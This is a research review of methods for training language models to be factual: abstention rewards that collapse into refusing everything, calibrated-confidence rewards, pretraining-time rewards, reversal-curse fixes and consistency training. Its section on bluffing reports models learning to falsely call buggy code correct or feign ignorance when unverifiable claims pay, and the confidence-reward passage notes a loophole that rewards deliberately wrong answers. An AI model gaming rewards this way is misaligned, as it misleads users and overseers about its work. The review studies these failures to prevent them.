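*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses training directly on the kind of rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. A right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. Suppose λ is 4.5, so that answering beats refusing only when the chance of being right is above about 82%, and the model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 20% on the rest. Answering everything then earns an average of −1.48 points per question, and refusing everything earns 0. The best policy is to answer only the easier half, which earns 0.23.

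Training can instead push the model to refuse everything. Large losses on hard questions make it less likely to answer them, and because the same network handles all questions, it also becomes less likely to answer easy ones. If s is the probability of answering, the training signal for changing s is proportional to s × (1 − s). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand tries, at which point the reward for answering easy questions has almost no effect.

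The usual RLHF penalty for drifting from the original model doesn't help, because its effect shrinks by the same factor. The training curve can also be misleading, because the average reward rises from −1.48 towards 0 as the model stops answering.

Standard GRPO can also change the rule, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of seven refusals and one answer, the answer's advantage is √7 (about 2.6) if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. When answers are this rare, every penalty has the same effect as a 1-point penalty, so the threshold becomes 50% instead of the one the developers chose.

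Che and colleagues tested the theory on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, using short factual questions. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less on 500 questions that it could reliably answer. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. The probability stayed at 1.000 in a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, so those questions caused the collapse. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly, then began answering again after more than 6,000 steps.

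Their remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report a confidence, c, between 0 and 1. The reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After training, software withholds any answer whose confidence is below the threshold. The first term is necessary because the rest of the reward favours predictable failure. Without it, a model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.79 on average if it reports that chance honestly, but it could earn 1 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Setting α above 1 removes this incentive. With α at 2, the 7-billion-parameter model passed the threshold on 98% of questions and got 94% right.

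Che and colleagues designed their training mix so that answering everything would lose points, and their model had to choose with its first token whether to answer or refuse. Other set-ups may be less fragile. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments after SFT, the fixed refusal rewards of 0.6 and 0.8 were higher than the model's accuracy of about 55%, so refusing everything would have earned a higher reward than answering everything. Yet the model refused only 42–44% of questions. It could search before deciding, which may have helped it tell easy questions from hard ones.

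### When rewards teach a model to bluff

Rewarding claims that the checker can't verify can also encourage false statements. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies models that judge whether a program has a bug. A test can confirm a bug if the model gives an input that triggers it, but no set of tests can prove a program correct. The model therefore gets b points whenever it says "correct", and r points when it says "buggy" and gives an input that makes the program fail.

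When a program is buggy, a model can bluff by saying "correct", which always earns b points. Looking for the bug earns r points with probability p, the model's success rate, so it earns p × r on average. The simplest prediction is that the model will stay honest if p × r ÷ b is above 1 and learn to bluff if it is below 1. One of their code models had a success rate of 73.5%. With r at 1, its ratio is 1.47 if "correct" earns 0.5 points and 0.92 if it earns 0.8.

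Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on two code models, logic puzzles with the same structure, and school maths problems. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, although some became much less honest before recovering. At ratios just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved quickly enough. In four runs on logic puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to 68–85% as more of the model's honest attempts succeeded.

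One experiment tested whether the model's improvement explained the recovery by replacing the checker with a lottery. The lottery rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's original success rate, so better attempts earned no extra reward. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, every lottery run collapsed. Of the runs with the real checker, five survived, two collapsed and two were inconclusive.

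Rewarding models too heavily for finding bugs causes the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, both code models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy. A safer schedule starts with a high ratio and lowers it once the model's success rate has risen. On the harder logic puzzles, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio of 0.92, measured by the original success rate, while models trained at that ratio from the start fell to 4–15%.

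The bluffing models could still tell true cases from false ones. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to a model's internal state on the logic puzzles before reinforcement learning. In ten models that later collapsed, the same probe still correctly ranked a randomly chosen pair of true and false cases 92–99% of the time.

In the maths experiment, the model can earn a reward without being checked by saying "I don't know", so a collapse means that it falsely claims ignorance. A ratio below 1 here means that the model's accuracy is below the confidence threshold, which is also when answering everything loses points in Che and colleagues' analysis. The model began with 70.1% accuracy. It stopped answering in two runs at a ratio of 0.78, which corresponds to a threshold of about 90%, but kept answering in one run at 0.94, or a threshold of about 75%. A developer who trains on Kalai and colleagues'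 rule may therefore need to start with a low threshold and raise it as the model improves.

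## What happens when rewards are applied during pretraining?

Applying rewards during pretraining can raise the factuality scores an automatic judge gives to a base model's writing, and can help a model memorise rare facts. However, the experiments are small, and nobody appears to have tested whether these gains persist after post-training.

### The argument that post-training comes too late

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta argue that developers add factuality and safety too late, after patterns learned earlier have already shaped what the model can do. They also think safety fixes made in post-training generalise poorly, since people keep finding prompts that get around them.

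Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) make a similar case about facts in *PretrainRL*. They say a model's knowledge is more "rigid" after post-training, so forcing in many new facts then makes it forget old ones. They argue that teaching it to say "I don't know" only hides the problem.

Some behavioural evidence supports this view. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) cite work by Ji and colleagues, who found that language models resist further training and revert to tendencies from pretraining. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites the same work for the finding that further fine-tuning quickly erases fine-tuned behaviour, while pretrained behaviour is far more robust.

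But post-training can clearly still change how often a model states falsehoods, as the gains from DPO with a factuality margin show. The case for rewards during pretraining therefore depends on whether they teach facts better or have longer-lasting effects.

### Self-Improving Pretraining

Tan and colleagues' method, Self-Improving Pretraining, splits a document into an opening and the 128 tokens that follow. Candidate continuations can include the original text, a rewrite by another model, and several attempts by the model in training (the learner). A strong model judges the candidates, and DPO trains the learner towards the better ones and away from the worse ones. The learner writes new attempts throughout training, so the rejected examples reflect its current mistakes.

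The original text and the rewrite matter most early in training, when the attempts of the model being trained are nonsense. In Tan and colleagues' runs, the judge mostly chose one of these two at first, then chose the model's attempts more often as they improved.

The factuality experiment used only part of this method. It started from a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama model that had already finished pretraining and used no rewritten text. The model wrote 16 continuations for each opening from SlimPajama, a filtered web corpus. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged each one using the original continuation as a reference. It gave 1 point for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one. The reward also included a general quality score based on pairwise comparisons of the model's continuations. Training lasted 2,000 steps.

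| Test | Starting model | Ordinary training on SlimPajama | Training with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing SlimPajama documents | 36.6 | 35.4 | 63.5 |
| FActScore prompts | 50.0 | 48.9 | 69.3 |
| HaluEval: summaries | 50.0 | 61.5 | 84.7 |
| HaluEval: questions | 50.1 | 51.4 | 58.5 |
| HaluEval: dialogue | 50.0 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| TruthfulQA: picking the one true answer | 22.4 | 21.5 | 27.7 |
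| TruthfulQA: probability given to true answers | 35.9 | 35.5 | 42.5 |
| Weighted average | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |

The gain in factuality came from the factuality part of the reward. When Tan and colleagues rewarded quality alone, the model's writing improved as much as it did with the full reward, but its factuality average was 43.6, about the same as after ordinary training.

### What the factuality scores measure

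The FActScore and HaluEval rows are win rates from comparisons of two answers, which is why the starting model scores about 50. A score of 69.3 means that the judge found the new model's answers more faithful in about 69% of comparisons, but both answers could still be mostly false. For these tests, the judge was also told not to penalise an answer for being generic or leaving out details, so a model could win by writing vaguely. The scores don't measure how many correct claims the answers contained, and the average of 57.6 is not the percentage of the model's claims that were true.

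A higher average also doesn't mean that a model knows more. Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger base model, scored 66.4% on MMLU, while the 1.4-billion-parameter model was close to chance before (26.4%) and after (27.9%) training with the judge. Yet Llama's average was only 26.3, far below the smaller model's starting average. Llama won 70.5% of the FActScore comparisons but only 8–15% of those on HaluEval.

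GPT-OSS-120B also did most of the scoring in these tests, and for the SlimPajama row it used the same instructions as in training. Some of the gain could therefore come from the learner adapting to how this judge scores. TruthfulQA does not have this problem because its answers are fixed in advance. Its two scores rose by 5.3 and 6.6 points over the starting model. These gains are much smaller, but they are better evidence of improvement. With eight attempts per opening instead of 16, the overall average was almost as high, at 56.9, but the TruthfulQA scores rose by only about two points.

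Tan and colleagues compared possible judges on 200 SlimPajama documents. When both models had the original text, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with GPT-4o on 57–95% of the learner's continuations, depending on the instructions. They differed more on the original continuations. With no reference and the lenient wording that Tan and colleagues preferred, GPT-OSS-120B labelled 21% of these as definite hallucinations, while GPT-4o labelled 2%.

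Under the training instructions, the judge must assume that the original continuation is accurate. This helps it check details it couldn't verify alone, but the reward still depends on the quality of the training text. If a web page repeats a myth, an attempt that also repeats it may receive full marks.

### Separating the effect of better text from the effect of rewards

Tan and colleagues trained models from scratch only in their safety experiment, but it helps to show the effect of rewritten text by itself. Their rewriting model copied safe passages and replaced unsafe ones. In the table, quality is the percentage of comparisons won against the original Llama model, which had much more training.

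| What the model learned to imitate | Safety | Quality after ordinary openings | Quality after unsafe openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 85.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Rewritten text | 96.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| The better of the original and the rewrite | 96.4 | 5.3 | 25.8 |
| The better of the rewrite and the learner's attempt | 97.5 | 32.4 | 12.1 |

Rewriting the text raised safety by 11.5 points, and adding the judge raised it by less than one more point. The judge had a much larger effect on quality, which rewriting left nearly unchanged. But even in the last two rows, the learner only imitated the winning candidate, so the experiment doesn't test whether pushing a model away from bad candidates helps during training from scratch.

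A second set of safety runs, which continued from the Llama model, did include that test. Imitating rewritten text raised safety from 76.9 to 86.5. DPO with the original text and one attempt reached only 82.5, but with 16 attempts it reached 91.1 and also improved quality. Negative examples therefore helped more than rewritten text only when the judge had many attempts to choose from.

The reward needs a quality score. In one run, imitating a single attempt without a judge produced a model that was 99.5% safe but won only 2% of quality comparisons, because it wrote meaningless strings of words and symbols. A reward for factuality alone could have the same result, since meaningless text contains no false claims.

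Nobody yet knows whether rewriting would contribute as much to factuality as it did to safety, since factual errors are harder to recognise than unsafe text. The two goals also need separate rewards. Safety training lowered the factuality average from 42.3 to 38.0. Factuality training raised safety from 76.9 to 85.1, but training for quality alone raised it to 84.9, so the factuality reward added almost nothing to safety.

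### PretrainRL and rare facts

Liu and colleagues blame many factual errors on imbalance in the corpus. Suppose the statement that brand A's shoes are red appears 1,000 times as often as the statement that brand B's shoes are blue. A model can predict most of this text well by linking "shoes are" with "red" and ignoring the brand, but it will give the wrong colour for brand B. As with the car-wash question, filtering out false statements would not help.

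Their method, PretrainRL, tries to lower the probability of the common wrong answer while teaching the right one:

1. The model answers factual questions using beam search, which keeps many of the most probable answers instead of just one.
2. A program finds the 20 answers that the model gives most often to each type of question, such as questions about capitals.
3. For each training question, the program randomly selects five of these as rejected answers and pairs each with the correct one.
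4. Training combines the DPO loss on these pairs with the ordinary next-token loss on the correct answer.

Beam search can also find true answers that the model would almost never generate. When one model was asked what Yungay is the capital of, the correct answer, Yungay Province, ranked 29th among 50 candidates, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³.

DPO alone is a poor way to teach such an answer, because its loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. If the true answer starts at 0.1% and the false one at 60%, cutting the false answer to 6% lowers the loss exactly as much as raising the true one to 1%. The probability removed from the false answer can then go to another false answer. The next-token loss prevents this by directly raising the probability of the true answer.

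The table shows accuracy on PopQA.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 16.3% | 23.7% |
| DPO only | 9.7% | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| Next-token loss only | 30.0% | 38.5% | 13.4% |
| Both (PretrainRL) | 37.7% | 48.6% | 50.2% |

Adding DPO to ordinary training raised the Qwen models' scores by about eight to ten points. The difference was much larger for Llama, but ordinary training left that model worse than it started, so the difference may reflect an unsuitable training set-up more than the benefit of DPO. On a second set of questions, from Wikidata, PretrainRL beat ordinary training by 11.5 points for Llama.

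Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of rejected answers. When Liu and colleagues selected them by popularity in the dataset instead of from the model's own answers, accuracy was 24.8% for Qwen3-4B and 35.5% for Qwen3-8B, both lower than with ordinary training, which uses no rejected answers. This fits Hamdan and Yuret's finding that near misses are the most useful negative examples.

Liu and colleagues trained and tested on the same question sets and describe no held-out questions. The scores measure how well each method makes a model memorise answers, not how the model handles new questions, and Qwen3-4B still got 62% of the questions wrong. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 19.4% to 63.4%, so larger models do seem to store more of the answers. It is unknown whether PretrainRL makes a model less likely to invent facts outside the training set.

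The results also give little support to the idea that post-training makes a model's knowledge hard to change. When Liu and colleagues applied the same method to the post-trained version of Qwen3-4B, it improved nearly as much as the base model. Its PopQA accuracy rose by 22.5 points, compared with 24.6 for the base model, and its gain on the Wikidata questions was 23.5 points, compared with 25.6.

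As a side effect, PretrainRL lowered Qwen3-4B's score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 71.8% to 66.1%, and its score on school maths problems from 83.6% to 81.0%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered them much further, to 4.0% and 0.5%. The model may have scored that low because it had learned to answer everything in a few words, so these scores are weak evidence that it lost the underlying skills.

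### The cost of judging pretraining text

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slower than ordinary pretraining but don't estimate how much computation it needs. Their settings allow a rough estimate. If each of the 256 items in a training batch was one opening, 2,000 steps covered 512,000 openings and about 8 million attempts. Comparing every pair among an opening's 16 attempts takes 120 comparisons, or about 61 million across all openings. At the same rate, judging continuations throughout Olmo 3's 5.5-trillion-token pretraining corpus would take about 5 trillion comparisons.

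Developers can reduce the compute this requires. Using eight attempts requires only 28 comparisons and gave about 95% of the factuality gain. Comparing each of the eight attempts with the original text, instead of with one another, lowered the factuality average by another 1.2 points but cut the quality win rate from 83.1% to 64.2%. Developers can also use a smaller judge, but in training for quality, a specially trained judge with 8 billion parameters produced a win rate of 72.1%, compared with 84.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. A small judge would probably be a worse substitute in factuality training because it stores fewer facts.

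Tan and colleagues expect the extra computation to become worthwhile as developers run out of new text. Nobody appears to have replicated their factuality result or that of Liu and colleagues, or tested the judge-based factuality reward on a model larger than 1.4 billion parameters.

### Do early gains survive post-training?

The best evidence that rewards before post-training have lasting effects comes from another experiment by Tan and colleagues, on reasoning. They had a strong model insert short explanations into web and maths text, then trained Llama 3 8B to imitate the result. Next, they rewarded Llama when the explanations it wrote led to a continuation that matched the original text. Finally, they trained all versions with the same reinforcement learning on maths problems.

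| Training before the final stage | Average on five reasoning tests |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Ordinary text | 16.5% |
| Text with explanations | 34.8% |
| Text with explanations, then rewards | 38.4% |

The early gains lasted, but most of them came from better text. The annotated text contributed 22.8 points, and rewards added another 3.6.

*RLP* (2025) reports a lasting advantage from rewarding reasoning during pretraining. After post-training, its model averaged 64.5% on science questions, compared with 58.9% for a model that had continued with ordinary pretraining. Before post-training, the method also raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's overall average from 60.7% to 65.0%. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) found that a 14-billion-parameter model performed better after later reinforcement learning if it had already been rewarded for predicting text.

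Later training can still add a lot. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning helped most when pretraining had covered difficult skills only partly. In those cases, it raised success on the hardest problems by more than 22 points, but it added little when pretraining had been thorough. These results may not apply to arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out by reasoning.

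Tice and colleagues studied the lasting effects of pretraining on behaviour by changing the training text instead of using rewards. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave one of them additional synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. They asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action. Before post-training, the model with the extra documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the figures were 9% and 34%.

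Another of their models was trained on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly. It was worse than the ordinary model before post-training but better afterwards. Early training can therefore affect the final model even when the behaviour it teaches doesn't persist, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that appeared often in the model's training data.

Calibration seems to persist through SFT only for some tasks. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared nine mixtures of pretraining text and measured how closely confidence matched accuracy before and after SFT. On commonsense questions, the mixtures that gave better calibration before SFT also tended to give better calibration afterwards, with a correlation of 0.73 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.54 for models with 1 billion. On questions about whether one sentence implies another, the correlation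 was about −0.4 at both sizes. With only nine mixtures, any correlation weaker than about 0.67 could easily be due to chance, so only the 0.73 result is reasonably firm.

Starting partway through pretraining can work better than starting at the beginning. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) began adding rewritten versions of harmful pages and examples of refusals at the start of pretraining, or after 20% or 60% of it. With ordinary sampling, the instruction-tuned models were safest when the additions began partway through. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the model with the earliest start scored 12.7%, while a model that saw only safe text throughout scored 6.0%. The rewritten pages may have contained facts that the filtered corpus lacked.

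Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit by adding documents only in the last 10% of base training. If factuality rewards work the same way, developers could apply them to an existing base model instead of repeating pretraining, which took about 20,000 GPU-hours for each of Tice and colleagues' models.

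## Can a model be trained to agree with itself?

Training can make a model answer more consistently when a question is reworded. Accuracy often rises as well, because correct answers tend to change less across rewordings than errors do. But training for agreement alone can also produce a model that gives the same false answer to every wording, or one that avoids definite answers.

### Rewording and reversal

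In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested BERT and similar models with 328 sentence patterns covering 38 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born. To make the task easier, they limited the models to plausible answers, such as a list of cities. For facts that BERT-large got right under at least one wording, its answers still matched on only 65% of pairs of wordings. For facts it never got right, they matched on 48%. Several training methods make use of this difference.

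Berglund and colleagues measured the reversal curse in 2023 by fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts, for example that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model correctly named the person from the description 96.7% of the time, but correctly described the person from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, the model gave the right description 50% of the time and never gave the right name from a description.

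Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, which normally helps recall, but all kept the same order. Adding other facts in both orders did not help either. This is likely because next-token training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A but does not make A more probable after B.

A similar gap appears with real facts. GPT-4 could name celebrities' parents 79% of the time. When Berglund and colleagues gave it the parents it had named and asked for their famous child, it succeeded 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success.

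Newer models are more consistent, but their answers still vary with wording. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) tested ten models on multiple-choice questions, each in three wordings. To make the test hard, Choi kept only questions that a small Llama model answered reliably in some wordings but not in others. The main measure is the standard deviation of accuracy across the three wordings, averaged over questions. (Choi reports its negative base-2 logarithm, converted back here.) On general-knowledge questions, this spread was 22.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and 9.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model would get a spread of roughly 9.3 points if its answer depended on the wording for one question in five or six.

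Nobody appears to have published either kind of test for the leading models of late 2026. The closest evidence is a recall test of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro by Calderon and colleagues. It included reversed questions, but the overall figures don't separate failures on those questions from other failures.

### Training on implications and contradictions

A model can often recognise that two statements conflict even if it is unsure which is true. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, use this ability to produce training data:

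1. Start with a set of seed statements, either from a trusted source or from the model itself.
2. Have the model write statements that each seed implies and statements that contradict it.
3. Ask the model how probable each statement is by itself.
4. Find the most probable way to label all the statements true or false without breaking a logical link. If the seed is true, its implications must be true and its contradictions false.
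5. Fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true.

Suppose the model generates the seed "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and gives it a probability of 60%. It gives 30% to an implication, "Australia's capital is on the coast", and 80% to a contradiction, "Canberra is the capital of Australia". The method multiplies the probabilities of the labels.

| Seed | Implication | Contradiction | Consistent? | Product |
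|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | True | No | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336 |
| True | True | False | Yes | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036 |
| False | False | True | Yes | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224 |

The first row has the highest product but contains a contradiction. The last row has the highest product among the consistent rows, so the method rejects the seed and trains on the statement about Canberra, even though the model gave the seed a higher probability of being true than false.

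If the seed comes from a trusted source, the method fixes its label as true and rejects any generated statement that conflicts with it. When the task is to judge claims, a rejected statement can become an example whose correct answer is "false".

Akyürek and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things. The method used only text the model had generated, and it raised accuracy from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the step that checks consistency, accuracy was 77.5%. They also used 250 pairs of similar claims in which only one claim is true, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the US and that she grew up in Scotland.

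| Training | Accuracy | Pairs with both claims judged true | Pairs with both claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 34.4% | 36.8% |
| Contradictions only | 72.0% | 12.0% | 47.6% |
| Implications and contradictions | 73.0% | 19.2% | 49.6% |

The model trained on contradictions alone accepted both claims in the fewest pairs, but it did not judge the most pairs correctly. On the remaining 40% of pairs, it either rejected both claims or accepted the wrong one.

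Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method improves accuracy on a question under two conditions. The model's answers to related seed questions must usually be right, which a widespread misconception can prevent, and seeing a right one must help enough with the new question. Suppose that at least 80% of the seed answers are right and the model currently answers the new question correctly 40% of the time. Seeing a correct related answer must then raise that to at least 50% on average. With correct seeds alone, the model would then give the right answer at least 40% of the time (80% of 50%), which matches its current accuracy, and any right answers it gives after wrong seeds would raise the total further.

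The method can also spread new information to related questions. If a model learns that the UK has a new prime minister, for example, it should also change its answer about who the prime minister is married to. After ordinary fine-tuning on ten new facts, Llama answered 0.7% of such indirect questions correctly, compared with 30.0% after training on the facts' implications too. With 1,000 new facts, the scores were 4.1% and 15.4%. The new facts in this test were deliberately false, so the method spreads the consequences of false statements as well as true ones.

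The method raised accuracy on reversed questions about celebrities' parents in Berglund and colleagues' reversal test from 2.2% to 48.3%, but lowered accuracy in the original direction from 95.3% to 87.9%. It helped less with descriptions. When the training sentences put the name first, it raised accuracy in the reverse direction only from 3.7% to 10.7%.

### Reversed text and stated rules

A more direct remedy for the reversal curse is to reverse the training text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train a model on every passage both forwards and backwards, but keep the words within chosen pieces, such as names, in their normal order. "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" would become "*Abyssal Melodies* composed Uriah Hawthorne", which gives the model practice at producing the composer after the work.

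The method did far better than ordinary training on reversal tasks when both used the same amount of computation. It also did better on standard tests when both used the same text, though it then needed about twice the computation. Golovneva and colleagues argue that more ordinary text will not remove the reversal curse, because most facts are rare however large the corpus is, and a rare fact may appear in only one direction.

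The training objective matters too. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task, while Llama scored zero. A fine-tuning method called BICO raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points.

Reversal is only one logical rule, and developers may want a model to respect many. Mousavi and Termehchy propose stating such rules declaratively, as database designers do: a developer writes "every employee is a person" once, and the training software works out how to enforce it. They consider several ways to do this:

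- Add the rules and related facts to the training text as sentences. This is simple, but a subject with many rules could produce more text than fits in the model's input.
- Represent each concept as a region in a geometric space, and add a loss whenever the region for "employee" extends outside the region for "person".
- Find the parameters that encode facts violating a rule, and edit them.

The last approach shares a problem with databases. Suppose the rule is that every employee is a person, and a model's beliefs include that Ana is an employee and that she is not a person. Changing either belief restores consistency, but the rule doesn't show which one is false. Mousavi and Termehchy suggest preferring the repair that changes the least, as database researchers often do, but the smallest change may not be the correct one. Their work is mainly a proposal, with preliminary tests on Llama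 2.

### Fine-tuning on reworded questions

Choi also tried to reduce sensitivity to wording through supervised fine-tuning. Each training example contains a question and a paraphrase, with instructions for the model to restate the question, write its own paraphrase, and check that the same option is still correct. The table gives results before and after this training. A smaller spread means greater consistency.

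| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | Spread, in points | Maths: accuracy | Spread, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

In maths, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, while Mistral became more accurate but slightly less consistent. A model that is always right and one that is always wrong both have a spread of zero, so the spread is only meaningful alongside accuracy.

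Llama's large improvement in consistency is also partly doubtful. Choi chose the test questions because Llama answered them inconsistently, so almost any change to the model could have made its answers look more stable. This problem affects the other two models much less, and their spread either fell by only 0.7 to 2.0 points or did not fall.

### When does agreement favour the truth?

Most loss and reward methods for consistency do not use known correct answers. They can still improve accuracy if the model's errors are spread across many different answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and divides the other 60% evenly among 12 wrong answers. A correct answer then matches the model's answer to another wording of the question 40% of the time, while each wrong answer matches only 5% of the time. A reward for matching therefore favours correct answers, even though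 the model is usually wrong.

Now suppose the whole 60% goes to a single misconception. It then matches 60% of the time, so the same reward favours it over the truth. Krestnikov's pretraining experiments with random and consistent maths errors showed a similar pattern.

Vague answers are another risk. "It depends on the circumstances" rarely conflicts with anything, so a model can earn a high reward for agreement by writing it in response to every question. To detect either failure, researchers have to measure accuracy separately from agreement, and for long answers they also have to measure how much information the answers contain. (Li and colleagues' Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning avoids the problem because, despite its name, it rewards factual accuracy.)

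### Penalising disagreement between wordings

The simplest loss for consistency penalises the divergence between a model's probabilities under different wordings of the same fact. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT with an early loss of this kind. BERT became more consistent, even on kinds of fact absent from that training, but not fully consistent.

An unsupervised version called swarm distillation applies the penalty to pairs of prompts, which pulls all the probabilities towards their average. Suppose the true answer has probabilities of 90%, 80% and 10% under three different wordings. The average is 60%, so the penalty raises the lowest probability but reduces the other two.

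*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote instead. The model answers each question under 4 to 15 prompt templates. If more than half of the templates produce the same answer, that answer becomes the training label for all of them. Otherwise, the question is skipped. A second loss pulls the model's predictions under the minority and less confident templates towards the average of its predictions under the most confident majority templates. In the example, it would pull the prediction for the third wording towards 85%.

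They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen templates give the same answer. For example, if seven of ten templates give one answer and three give another, 24 of the 45 possible pairs match, so agreement is 53%. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The table shows five of the 11 tests for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters.

| Test | Agreement | F1 |
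|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 50.9 → 77.0 | 35.4 → 70.3 |
| ANLI R1 (whether one text implies another) | 52.3 → 78.9 | 39.2 → 58.4 |
| StoryCloze (choosing the end of a story) | 85.2 → 97.3 | 85.4 → 96.3 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 74.3 → 75.2 | 42.4 → 41.7 |
| WiC (whether a word has the same meaning twice) | 85.0 → 87.0 | 11.5 → 10.0 |

Across all 11 tests, agreement rose by an average of 11.6 points and F1 by 8.9. Swarm distillation, by comparison, lowered agreement by 0.4 points and raised F1 by 1.4. Most of the benefit came from the majority labels, since training on them without the second loss raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4.

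The WiC result shows that a model can be consistent without being accurate. Before training, the model already gave matching answers 85% of the time despite its very low F1, and training made it more consistent and slightly less accurate. The effect was larger for a Llama model, whose agreement on WiC rose from 59.5% to 65.1% while its F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8. Hejabi and colleagues found that majority labels were least reliable on the tests where the Qwen model was weakest, as expected from the argument about scattered errors.

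The gains extended beyond the training questions. When the researchers trained the Qwen model on one dataset and tested it on another, F1 rose in 74 of 80 combinations and agreement rose in 64. The model also improved on prompt templates not used in training. But every test had a fixed list of answers, so votes were easy to count. Longer answers need a measure of how similar they are instead.

### Rewarding similar answers

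*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), from Capital One and the University of Maryland, applies reinforcement learning to models that answer from retrieved documents. Rewording a question can change both which documents are retrieved and how the model uses them. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B's answers to different wordings of a question agreed 77.8% of the time, as scored by a judge model. Agreement rose only to 88.5% when every wording came with the same documents, so differences in retrieval were not the only cause of the disagreement.

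The method, Con-RAG, generates four answers to each of six rewordings of a question. Each answer's reward is its average similarity to the answers for the other wordings, and GRPO uses these rewards to train the model. Con-RAG measures similarity by overlap in words and short phrases, which is quick to compute. Comparing every answer with all the answers for the other wordings would take 480 calculations per question, so the researchers sample three comparisons for each answer, or 72 in total.

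Rewordings need checking because they can change a question's answer. In an early trial, a model turned a question about someone's nationality into one about ethnic background. For short questions, the researchers therefore gave the rewording model the correct answer and told it to preserve that answer. On one test, accuracy was 37.0% on the original questions, 36.4% on these rewordings, and 27.4% on rewordings made without the answer. Some measured inconsistency may thus come from bad paraphrases, and training on those paraphrases could make a model ignore real differences between questions.

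An experiment on TriviaQA with a smaller Qwen model separated the reward for agreement from a reward for matching the correct answer.

| Reward | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Agreement only | 51.5% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 81.8% |

Rewarding the model only for agreeing with itself raised accuracy by 9.5 points, though the correct answers still helped produce the rewordings. Adding a reward for accuracy raised it by another 8.5 points.

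For longer answers, the researchers trained the model without correct answers or an accuracy reward. They used a small penalty for drift to stop it from collapsing into generic text. They trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on ELI5 and Natural Questions, then tested each trained model on both datasets. If a model had learned safe phrases for one dataset, its accuracy should have dropped sharply on the other.

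| Tested on | Trained on | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | No training | 74.0% | 62.8% |
| ELI5 | ELI5 | 78.0% | 72.7% |
| ELI5 | Natural Questions | 74.0% | 69.5% |
| Natural Questions | No training | 61.0% | 53.2% |
| Natural Questions | Natural Questions | 59.0% | 59.3% |
| Natural Questions | ELI5 | 57.0% | 56.8% |

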